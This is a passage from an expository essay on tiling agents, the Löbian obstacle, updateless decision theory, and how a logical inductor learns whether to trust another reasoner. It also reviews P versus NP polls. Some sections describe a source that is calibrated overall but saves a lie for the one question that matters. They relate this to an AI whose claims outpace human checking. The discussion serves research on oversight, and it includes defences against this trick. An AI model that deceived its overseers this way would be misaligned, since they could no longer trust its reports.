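3. The successor will take its fallback action unless it has a proof in T′ that another action is at least as good.
4. Whatever T′ proves of this kind is true.
5. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its own fallback, and so at least as well as the present agent's.

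Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves the first two steps, which concern the agent's environment. T can prove the third from the successor's code. The argument holds for whatever action the successor takes, without predicting a particular one, so the model satisfies the Vingean principle.

Step 4 is the soundness schema for T′, applied to comparisons between actions. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves step 4 only if it already proves that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be the worst choice available, which is rarely true, and no one would want T to prove it. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The designers approved the original agent because they believed T was sound, but the agent cannot make the same argument for its successor within T.

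Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent tiles if it approves of successors that reason and choose by the same standards it does, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

### Putting off a task forever

Adding step 4 to T as an axiom, with T′ equal to T, makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that could follow. An agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next time step. It reasons that at the next time step it will either press the button or have an argument showing that it will press it later. Since it will press the button either way, it decides it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every later time step, so the agent never presses the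 button.

They call this the procrastination paradox. It requires only enough trust in the later self's reasoning and does not depend on the details of formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares say that a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, based on 2013 work by Christiano and others, has almost the same problem.

An agent that reasons in ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle stops it from proving that waiting is safe. A remedy that lets agents trust their successors must therefore avoid bringing the paradox back.

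### Trust that weakens, and trust in fewer claims

The simplest remedy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ and the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆'s theorems are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the problem. Each generation may have more computing time than the last, but it has weaker axioms and can justify fewer further changes.

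Fallenstein and Soares also report a result that allows any number of rewrites. There are infinite sequences of sound theories in which an agent using any theory Tₙ can trust a successor using the next one, Tₙ₊₁, so the agent never runs out of theories. However, this trust covers only claims of the form "every number passes this computable test". Goldbach's conjecture has this form, and so does "the agent never destroys the world" if a program can compute what happens in the environment up to any given time. "The agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form, so the argument for procrastinating fails.

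Trusting a theory on claims of this form requires only believing that it is consistent. We can therefore build such a sequence by letting Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the statement "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZF is consistent, Tₙ proves by calculation that n does not encode such a proof, so it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

It is less obvious that the theories are consistent. To show that they are, consider ZF plus the axiom that the 748-state machine halts, which is false but does not make the theory inconsistent. This enlarged theory proves that some number c, larger than any we could name, encodes a contradiction in ZF. The statement added to T_c is then trivially true, so T_c is consistent. This makes the statement added to the theory before T_c true, so that theory is consistent too, and the same argument can be repeated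 down to Tₙ. The enlarged theory therefore proves that Tₙ is consistent. If Tₙ did contain a contradiction, the enlarged theory could also prove that by calculation, so it would be inconsistent, which it is not.

Each agent can approve the next, but none of the theories in this sequence can prove that the approvals will go on forever, since that would require proving that ZF is consistent.

Most decisions concern how good an action is, rather than whether a disaster ever happens. Fallenstein and Soares put these comparisons into the required form by giving less weight to later rewards, so that the total is finite. For any two cut-off dates, they count the proposed action's rewards up to the first date and assume that it earns the maximum possible afterwards. They count the fallback's rewards up to the second date and assume that it earns nothing afterwards. The proposed action is at least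 as good as the fallback if and only if its figure is at least as high as the fallback's for every pair of dates, and a program can check any given pair. This doesn't work for an agent that is indifferent to when it presses the button, because such an agent gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, keeps the same theory for every generation and changes what the agent has to prove. In his problem, somebody either offers a program chocolate or shows it the code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors should lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

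In Payor's first attempt, a program is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it takes chocolate. The agent accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is good. For the agent to accept a copy of itself, T must prove that the agent is good, and therefore that any program T proves good is good. If Y refuses chocolate, T can prove that Y is not good, so T would also have to prove that it never proves Y good. T would then be proving its own consistency, which no consistent T can do.

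Payor's second attempt uses a different standard, which we can call "certified". A program is certified if it takes chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is certified. The new agent accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is certified. T can easily prove that this agent is certified, because it takes chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be certified. The agent therefore accepts a copy of itself.

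The agent has proved that there will be a proof about each successor when it comes along, and it no longer has to prove in advance that all such proofs are right. Payor suspects that the first attempt fails because a proof of fixed length has to establish that future proofs of any length are right.

The definition of "certified" refers to itself, but only inside the phrase "T proves", and Gödel's technique allows this kind of self-reference. A commenter objected that many different standards might satisfy the definition, so that agents using different ones would not trust each other. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem implies that all these standards are provably equivalent.

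The agent still cannot conclude that its successors will all take chocolate, but someone who believes T is sound can. If T proves that the first successor is certified, then that successor is certified, so it takes chocolate and accepts only successors with proofs of their own. The same reasoning applies to each of them.

If T is not sound, the second agent can make mistakes that the first would not. Let T be ZF plus the false axiom that the 748-state machine halts. This theory is consistent, but it proves that ZF is inconsistent. It therefore also proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every statement, including that every program is certified. Suppose Y takes chocolate and accepts any successor. T proves that Y is certified, so the second agent accepts Y, which may then accept a program that refuses chocolate. The first agent would have rejected Y, because T also proves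 that one of the chains starting with Y contains a program that refuses chocolate. The second agent can approve of itself only by relying more heavily on the soundness of T, which it cannot establish.

Payor describes his solution as brittle and specific to this problem. For example, the agent rejects a successor that accepts Y when T proves that T proves Y is certified. If T is sound, this successor accepts exactly the same programs as the agent does, but T cannot generally infer "a proof exists" from "T proves that a proof exists".

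In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin also proposes attaching a proof to each change as it arises, in her case for software that can inspect and modify itself. She argues that requiring these proofs makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system.

### Expected utility in place of proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust therefore always depends on which modifications are available. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones.

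Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if it predicts you would have paid after heads. Someone who sees heads and considers only what can happen from then on will refuse to pay. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. It should have little need to bind its later self, which already acts on the plan the earlier self would have chosen.

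An agent using the later of the theory's two versions chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. This is because another policy can produce the same behaviour without self-modification. But they find the result unsatisfying because the single calculation determines every action, so the agent never has to trust a later decision.

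The earlier version chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose in other situations. This fits the Vingean principle better, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, knowing which attempt it is on but not what it pressed the other time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other attempt, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times, although it would have modified itself to press green if it could. Demski and colleagues first prove a tiling theorem that assumes such problems do not arise. They criticise their own proof for resting the agent's self-trust on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

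Their third theorem uses more detailed assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the agent's action for exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing an action by self-modification is worth the same as behaving identically now and taking that action anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the other action to a calculation of the best pair of actions is worth at least as much as naming the best pair now |
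| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best other action, considered separately, is also part of the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows its decision rule, but need not know which actions the rule will produce |

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A modification that forces some action is worth no more than the best pair of actions. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that this pair is worth no more than leaving the other action to the calculation. The last two assumptions imply that the agent expects to take the calculated action anyway, so it cannot gain by forcing one.

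The result is Vingean because the agent does not need to know what it will do, though it does have to know how good its action will be. Suppose the best move it can name now has an expected value of 6, but it expects the move it chooses later to be worth only 5.5 because it suspects that its later calculation will contain mistakes. It would then prefer to force the move it can name now. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this case out by requiring the expected value of the later choice to be at least 6. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

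The concession matters because, before deferring, P mainly wants to know how good Q's conclusions will be. The assumption also sets only a minimum, so an agent that overestimates its later choices can satisfy it. The theorem would then show that the agent is content with its later self, whether or not it should be.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned set of notes, relaxes the assumption. If the later choice may fall short by up to ε, a modification can be worth at most ε more than the best alternative, because the proof uses the assumption only once. The notes also argue that the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that learns from a long series of decisions. This is less helpful when P must make a single irreversible decision. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is,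 because it will never have seen all the consequences.

Demski and colleagues hope to prove a more realistic theorem by starting from logical inductors. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything. The agent might therefore follow commitments it would have made before thinking about the subject at all. They conjecture that extra conditions on the credences would solve this problem, but they have no proof.

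### Adopting credences and approving actions

P can defer to a successor's credences without approving its actions. Suppose P has built a chess program whose estimates are excellent. The program gives one move a 90 per cent chance of winning and another a 20 per cent chance, and P adopts both figures. But because of a mistake in the code, the program plays the move with the lowest chance. P would be wrong to let it play, even though P is right to accept all its credences. Similarly, an expert with accurate beliefs may make bad choices for P if the expert's aims differ from P's.

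Shared aims do not guarantee approval either. In the two-button example, both selves want the same money, start from the same credences, and can accept each other's estimate that red is worth $4 and green only $2. Yet either self would change both presses to green if it could.

P can also approve a successor's actions without adopting its beliefs. In the proof-based model, an untrusted suggester can influence the agent's actions because the agent checks each proof itself and need not believe anything else the suggester reports.

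### Agents that distrust their later selves

An agent may distrust its later selves, act on that distrust and find that its predictions were correct. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives the example of Dean, who wants to be hard-working and stays up late. He could get more done by going to bed early, but he does not believe he would work hard the next day if he did.

The post treats an agent as a series of selves, one for each moment of choice. All the selves value choices in the same way, and each gives less weight to later rewards. A self is "locally rational" if it makes the best choice given its beliefs about what later selves will do. The post gives a formal example in which every self is locally rational and predicts its successors correctly, but the selves earn much less than they could.

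In a simple example, each day's self can take 0, 1 or 3 points, and a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 points today. Each self takes 1 point if every earlier self did, and 0 otherwise. If today's self takes 1 point, the total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it takes 3 points, all later selves take 0, so the total is 3. It therefore takes 1 point, and so does every later self, although taking 3 points every day would be worth 30.

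The arrangement depends on a threat that no sensible self would carry out. If an earlier self had taken 3 points, the next self could carry out the threat and take 0, or take 3 and be better off. The post raises this problem and suggests that the threat might be credible if the agent saw itself as someone whose later selves cannot be trusted.

The problem extends beyond this example. Suppose that all the selves want to maximize the same discounted total of daily rewards, that no day's reward can exceed some fixed limit, and that each self knows what the earlier ones did. If every self would make the best choice in every situation, including situations that never arise, and predicts its successors correctly, then their combined plan is the best possible. This is a standard result in dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions. In this setting, self-distrust that lowers the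 total can therefore persist only if some self has false beliefs or would choose badly in some situation.

Self-distrust is easier to explain when the selves want different things or cannot see each other's choices. Someone who wants to get up at six tomorrow may correctly predict that their morning self will prefer to stay in bed, so it is reasonable for them to set several alarms. In the button example, the two selves want the same thing, but neither knows what the other pressed, so each may press red because it expects the other to.

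## Learning from checked answers to trust unchecked ones

Someone who cannot prove that a source is reliable can still count how often it has been right. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who wanted proofs. In their version of the story, Hardy verifies enough of the formulas to start believing new ones without checking them, including some whose proofs are far too long for him to find.

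### A source that never makes mistakes

The theorem behind this story is Provability Induction, which shows that if a program efficiently generates a list of theorems, a logical inductor comes to believe them before anyone proves them. The program corresponds to Ramanujan in the story. If it lists only refutable statements, the inductor comes to disbelieve them just as early.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input proves it for that input. If the run for input n takes 2ⁿ days, the proof for input 100 will take far longer than the age of the universe. In the long run, the inductor nevertheless believes by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. Another theorem, Persistence of Knowledge, implies that it keeps believing this until the proof arrives.

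The theorem applies only if the source never writes down a falsehood. It would not cover a source that was wrong about one formula in a hundred, and the real Ramanujan made some mistakes, including about prime numbers. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the learning takes, so Hardy cannot use it to find out whether 120 verified formulas are enough.

### What another reasoner's 0.8 is worth

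Most sources make mistakes, and some of them say how sure they are. Suppose that Q reports a credence in each of a long series of statements φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and that P is a logical inductor. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The bias of P's credences over the first n statements is

B(n) = Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where the weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, pick out the statements of interest. To study Q's reports of 0.8, we can set wᵢ to 1 when Q reports 0.8 and to 0 otherwise. A positive bias means that P has been too confident on average. An efficient rule must produce the weights, and their sum must grow without limit.

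Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about this bias. Under Unbiasedness From Feedback, B(n) tends to 0 if an efficient program can work out the answer to each selected question before the next one comes up. Recurring Unbiasedness does not require timely answers, but its guarantee is weaker. B(n) repeatedly comes as close to 0 as you like, so 0 is the only limit it can have, but it may move far away in between.

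Garrabrant and colleagues show how large these excursions can be. Their example begins with one statement that a certain very late digit of π is even, followed by ten statements that a second such digit is even, 100 about a third digit, 1,000 about a fourth, and so on. Assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits, 0.5 is the right credence in every statement, and the inductor's credences tend to it. But each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups together. At the end of a true group, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true, so a reasoner whose credence is always 0.5 has a bias of −0.4 or lower. At the end of a false group, the bias is at least 0.4. P can avoid these swings by considering one statement from a group and waiting for its answer before choosing another. Unbiasedness From Feedback then applies, but only to the few statements that P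 selects.

Suppose answers do arrive in time, and P has checked 500 statements to which Q gave 0.8. If 400 of them were true and the proportion stays the same, P's credences in such statements must average about 0.8 in the long run, so P can adopt Q's figure. If only 300 had been true, P's credences would have to average about 0.6. If P had copied 0.8 anyway, a trader could have sold P a share in each statement for 80 cents, collecting $400 and paying out $300.

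P may know something that separates the likelier statements from the rest, so an average of 0.6 does not imply a credence of 0.6 in each. Suppose 400 of the 500 statements were true, and P had found supporting calculations for 250 of the 500. If 240 of those 250 were true, and 160 of the other 250, P should use 0.96 for the first group and 0.64 for the second instead of Q's 0.8.

Another theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues, Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies, covers individual statements. Let cₙ be a corrected figure for Q's n-th report, such as 0.6 whenever Q reports 0.8. Suppose no efficient rule, even one that uses P's own credences, can pick out an endless series of statements on which the truth differs from cₙ on average. This need only hold for rules that place a limited amount of weight on statements that come up while P is waiting for earlier answers. Then Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ cₙ.

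The theorems therefore support corrected deference, in which P uses the record to work out what credence Q's 0.8 warrants and adopts that credence. P should copy the 0.8 unchanged only if it needs no correction and P has no relevant information of its own. The theorems concern an inductor's own credences, so applying them to a second reasoner is an inference.

With corrected deference, P can also learn from sources it should never copy. The source with the sign error, which gives 0.2 to true statements and 0.8 to false ones, fails Total Trust, and P should not let it make decisions. But once P has seen that none of the statements it gives 0.8 are true, P can infer every answer from its reports.

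P needs Q's exact report on each statement, including the ones Q got wrong, in time to use it. The theorems also require that an efficient rule produce the weights and the corrected figures. If Q is a polynomial-time program, the rule can run Q. A source that runs for exponentially longer would be more useful, but no efficient rule could reproduce its reports, so somebody would have to supply them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues mention, without giving details, that one can supply an inductor with random bits this way. Supplying reports seems no harder, but the theorems as stated do not cover it.

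They also describe an endless series, and P has only 500 answers. If these are independent, like draws from a large stock of similar questions, the standard margin of error on 0.8 is about 3.5 percentage points. But if the 500 statements came in groups like the ones about π, they would depend on only four digits. If the first, second and fourth digits were even and the third odd, exactly 400 of the statements would be true, and P would have learned almost nothing about Q from them.

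### Unchecked questions that differ from the checked ones

The questions that P has checked are likely to be easier than those that P has not, and a spotless record on easy cases can be misleading even in pure mathematics. *could we have felt evidence for sdp p* (2014), a blog post, gives the example of li(x), a formula that approximates the number of primes below x. Gauss noticed that li(x) always slightly overestimated this count for numbers of reasonable size. Mathematicians widely believed for over a century that it always would, until John Littlewood proved otherwise. The exceptions lay far beyond any case that anyone had checked.

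P can look for such a trend by sorting the record by a sign of difficulty visible in advance. Suppose 200 of the 500 questions had been open for less than a year when Q reported 0.8, and 180 of them proved true. Of the 200 that had been open for one to ten years, 160 proved true, and of the 100 older ones, only 60 did. The total is still 400, but P should not give 0.8 to a question that has been open for fifty years. The record suggests 0.6 at most, and P has to guess how much further the rate falls for questions that old. Sorting by proof length would not help, because P does not know how long a proof will be before someone finds it.

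Another problem arises if Q chooses which questions to answer. If Q answers only questions on its favourite topics, its record is a fair guide to its future answers on those topics, but not to its answers on others. Q may also choose questions in order to deceive P. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can improve its calibration by giving 80 per cent to statements it is sure are true. Q could report 0.8 for four easy theorems and then for one statement it knows to be false, and repeat this indefinitely, so that exactly 80 per cent of the statements are true. If P needs to act only on the fifth statement in each group, P will be wrong every time, much like the mathematician whom a troll misleads with carefully chosen theorems.

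P can prevent this by choosing the questions. If P draws 500 at random from a list of 10,000 and Q must answer all 10,000, the checked answers are representative of the rest. But P must be able to check any question drawn, so the list cannot include famous open conjectures, which are often what P most wants to know about.

### One question that matters more than the rest

Q might also be accurate on every question until an important one comes up. The unbiasedness theorems don't protect P against this, because they concern averages over infinite sequences. If Q states a million truths and then one falsehood, and P believes them all, P's bias rises by only about one millionth. A trader who bets against P on the last statement gains at most a dollar, which doesn't count as exploitation.

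Demski makes a related point in a description of his research for MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety. He notes that it is harder to generalise from observations of intelligent agents, because they can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. For example, a person with a good reputation may be waiting to exploit it when more is at stake.

One defence is to hide which question matters. If P mixes it with 500 others and Q cannot pick it out, Q cannot save its one lie for that question. An obscure lemma is easier to hide this way than a conjecture that every mathematician would recognise.

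Even an honest source with a perfect record may not be reliable enough when the stakes are high. Suppose Q claimed to be certain of 500 statements and all of them turned out to be true. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next such claim a credence of 501/502. If P would gain $1 by acting on the claim if it is true and lose $1,000 if it is false, P should expect to lose about 99 cents on average.

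### Questions that the axioms do not settle

The unbiasedness theorems apply only to statements that the axioms prove or refute. A statement the axioms leave undecided never enters the record, because nobody can check Q's answer from them. A logical inductor's credence in such a statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

The credence an inductor settles on for an undecided sentence depends on more than the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's limiting credences form a coherent probability distribution over the consistent ways of answering every question the theory leaves open. There are many such distributions. Suppose one inductor starts by giving a large budget to a trader that buys shares in φ, while another gives a large budget to a trader that sells them. If the axioms leave φ undecided, the shares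 never pay out, and no proof ever shows that either trader was wrong. The two inductors may then settle on different credences in φ, say 0.7 and 0.3.

If P and Q are these two inductors, P has no reason to adopt Q's credence merely because Q has run a billion days longer. P also usually cannot tell whether a question is of this kind. If Q reports 0.8 for a long-unresolved conjecture, that number may come from Q's long experience with similar conjectures or from its starting budgets.

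### When one inductor should trust another

Demski now works on this problem directly. On another page for the same programme, he describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks, "When should one inductor trust another?" He previously concentrated on improving decision theory, including updateless decision theory, but now gives that lower priority because he wants a model closer to what happens in the leading AI laboratories.

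Demski has also argued that one logical inductor will not always trust another, even one that has been running for far longer. He expects them to trust each other eventually on matters where they get enough feedback, though he relies on an unpublished theorem for this. For undecidable sentences, he sees no reason for one inductor to consider the other's reasoning good.

Feedback could produce this trust. A trader could buy shares in φ from the first inductor whenever the second reports a credence above the current price, and sell them whenever the report is lower. If the second inductor's reports are more accurate than the prices, this trader makes money as the answers arrive, and the first inductor's prices must move until the profits stop. Another trader can bet on corrected versions of the reports. Neither trader gets feedback from undecided questions, because no answers arrive.

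In Demski's model, feedback arrives only as fast as people can check claims. If the AI produces claims much faster than people can settle them, Unbiasedness From Feedback covers only a sparse selection of claims, each checked before people select the next. The first inductor also represents philosophical progress, and some philosophical questions may never have an answer anyone can check.

### Polls about P versus NP

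People often face this problem with experts who have no record on comparable questions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are equal. In 2001, the computer scientist William Gasarch polled 100 respondents, mostly theorists, and he reported their opinions in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002). He ran two more polls in 2011 and 2018, and published them in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019).

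| Poll | Respondents | Unequal | Equal | Other answers or none | "Unequal" among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

*Guess Which Way?* (2024) takes the rise from 61 to 83 to 88 per cent as growing confidence that the classes differ. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020), which models mathematicians as updating probabilities over open questions, likewise gives this as an example of a claim whose probability has risen over several decades. The polls are weaker evidence of growing confidence than they look, because among people who chose a side, the share who said the classes differ hardly changed. The figure rose mainly because fewer people declined to choose, partly because of the format. Respondents to the first two polls wrote whatever they liked, whereas the third used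 an online form with boxes for yes and no, and Gasarch suspects that many people felt obliged to tick one.

A poll shows how many theorists hold an opinion, not how confident they are. If every theorist had a credence of 0.6 that P and NP differ, all of them would vote "unequal" and the result would be 100 per cent. In the second poll, Scott Aaronson compared his belief to his confidence that a 500-foot robotic marmoset from Venus would not devour him the next day. In the third, Dmytro Taranovsky agreed with the majority but saw "substantial uncertainty", and his vote counted the same as Aaronson's. Gasarch did not ask people how confident they were in the first two polls, but in both, about 11 per cent of those who voted "unequal" volunteered that they had doubts.

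Another question in the third poll shows that a vote can leave out much of what the voter thinks. Gasarch asked people who had voted "unequal" to imagine three experts telling them that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of 89 respondents, 72 still thought the answer would be "unequal", and 17 switched. Gasarch would switch too, because a clever algorithm could show tomorrow that the classes are equal, while a proof that they differ seems very far away. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in "unequal" should switch if the news would be more than nine times as likely with equal classes as with unequal ones.

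The votes also depend on who takes part. In Gasarch's third poll, 99 per cent of the experts, meaning respondents who had thought seriously about the problem, voted "unequal", against 87 per cent of the others. But for these shares to average 88 per cent, only about ten of the 124 respondents could have been experts, and no group of ten can split 99 to 1. Gasarch calls his percentages approximate, and this one probably means "nearly all". On whether programs that use random numbers can solve more problems in polynomial time than ordinary ones, 98 per cent of the experts said no, but only 60 per cent of the others did. A non-specialist who relied on the overall figure of 65 per cent would greatly underestimate how many experts said no.

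The experts' votes are not independent evidence, either. Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, wrote in the first poll that the only supporting argument he could offer was the failure of all efforts to find fast algorithms. Everyone in the field knows about those failures, so a hundred votes based on them may be worth little more than one.

To correct for this, we would need to know how often the field has been right before. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edited the column that carried Gasarch's second poll, recalled three beliefs that most theorists held until proofs overturned them. One was that interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover, could not handle every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Adi Shamir proved that they can. The blog post *conventional wisdom and pnp* adds that the logician Georg Kreisel expected one approach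 to Hilbert's tenth problem to fail because it would prove too much, but Yuri Matiyasevich made it work. *Guess Which Way?* argues, however, that people guess many answers correctly before anyone proves them, such as the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. These writers chose their examples to make a point, so we cannot calculate a success rate from them.

In the first poll, Ron Fagin of IBM wrote that he had proved at least twice that NP differs from a closely related class, and at least twice that the two are equal. The longest-lasting of these proofs held up for about three days and fooled some very smart people. This record gives him good reason to wait a week before believing the next proof he finds.

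A useful record would include every question on which somebody polled specialists before it was solved, whichever way it turned out. The polls could record headcounts rather than credences. If majorities of about 88 per cent had been right nine times out of ten, a non-specialist could start from 0.9 on the next question with a similar majority. For P versus NP, they would then need to allow for its having stayed open much longer than most. Gasarch's polls will add one entry to the record if anyone ever settles that question.
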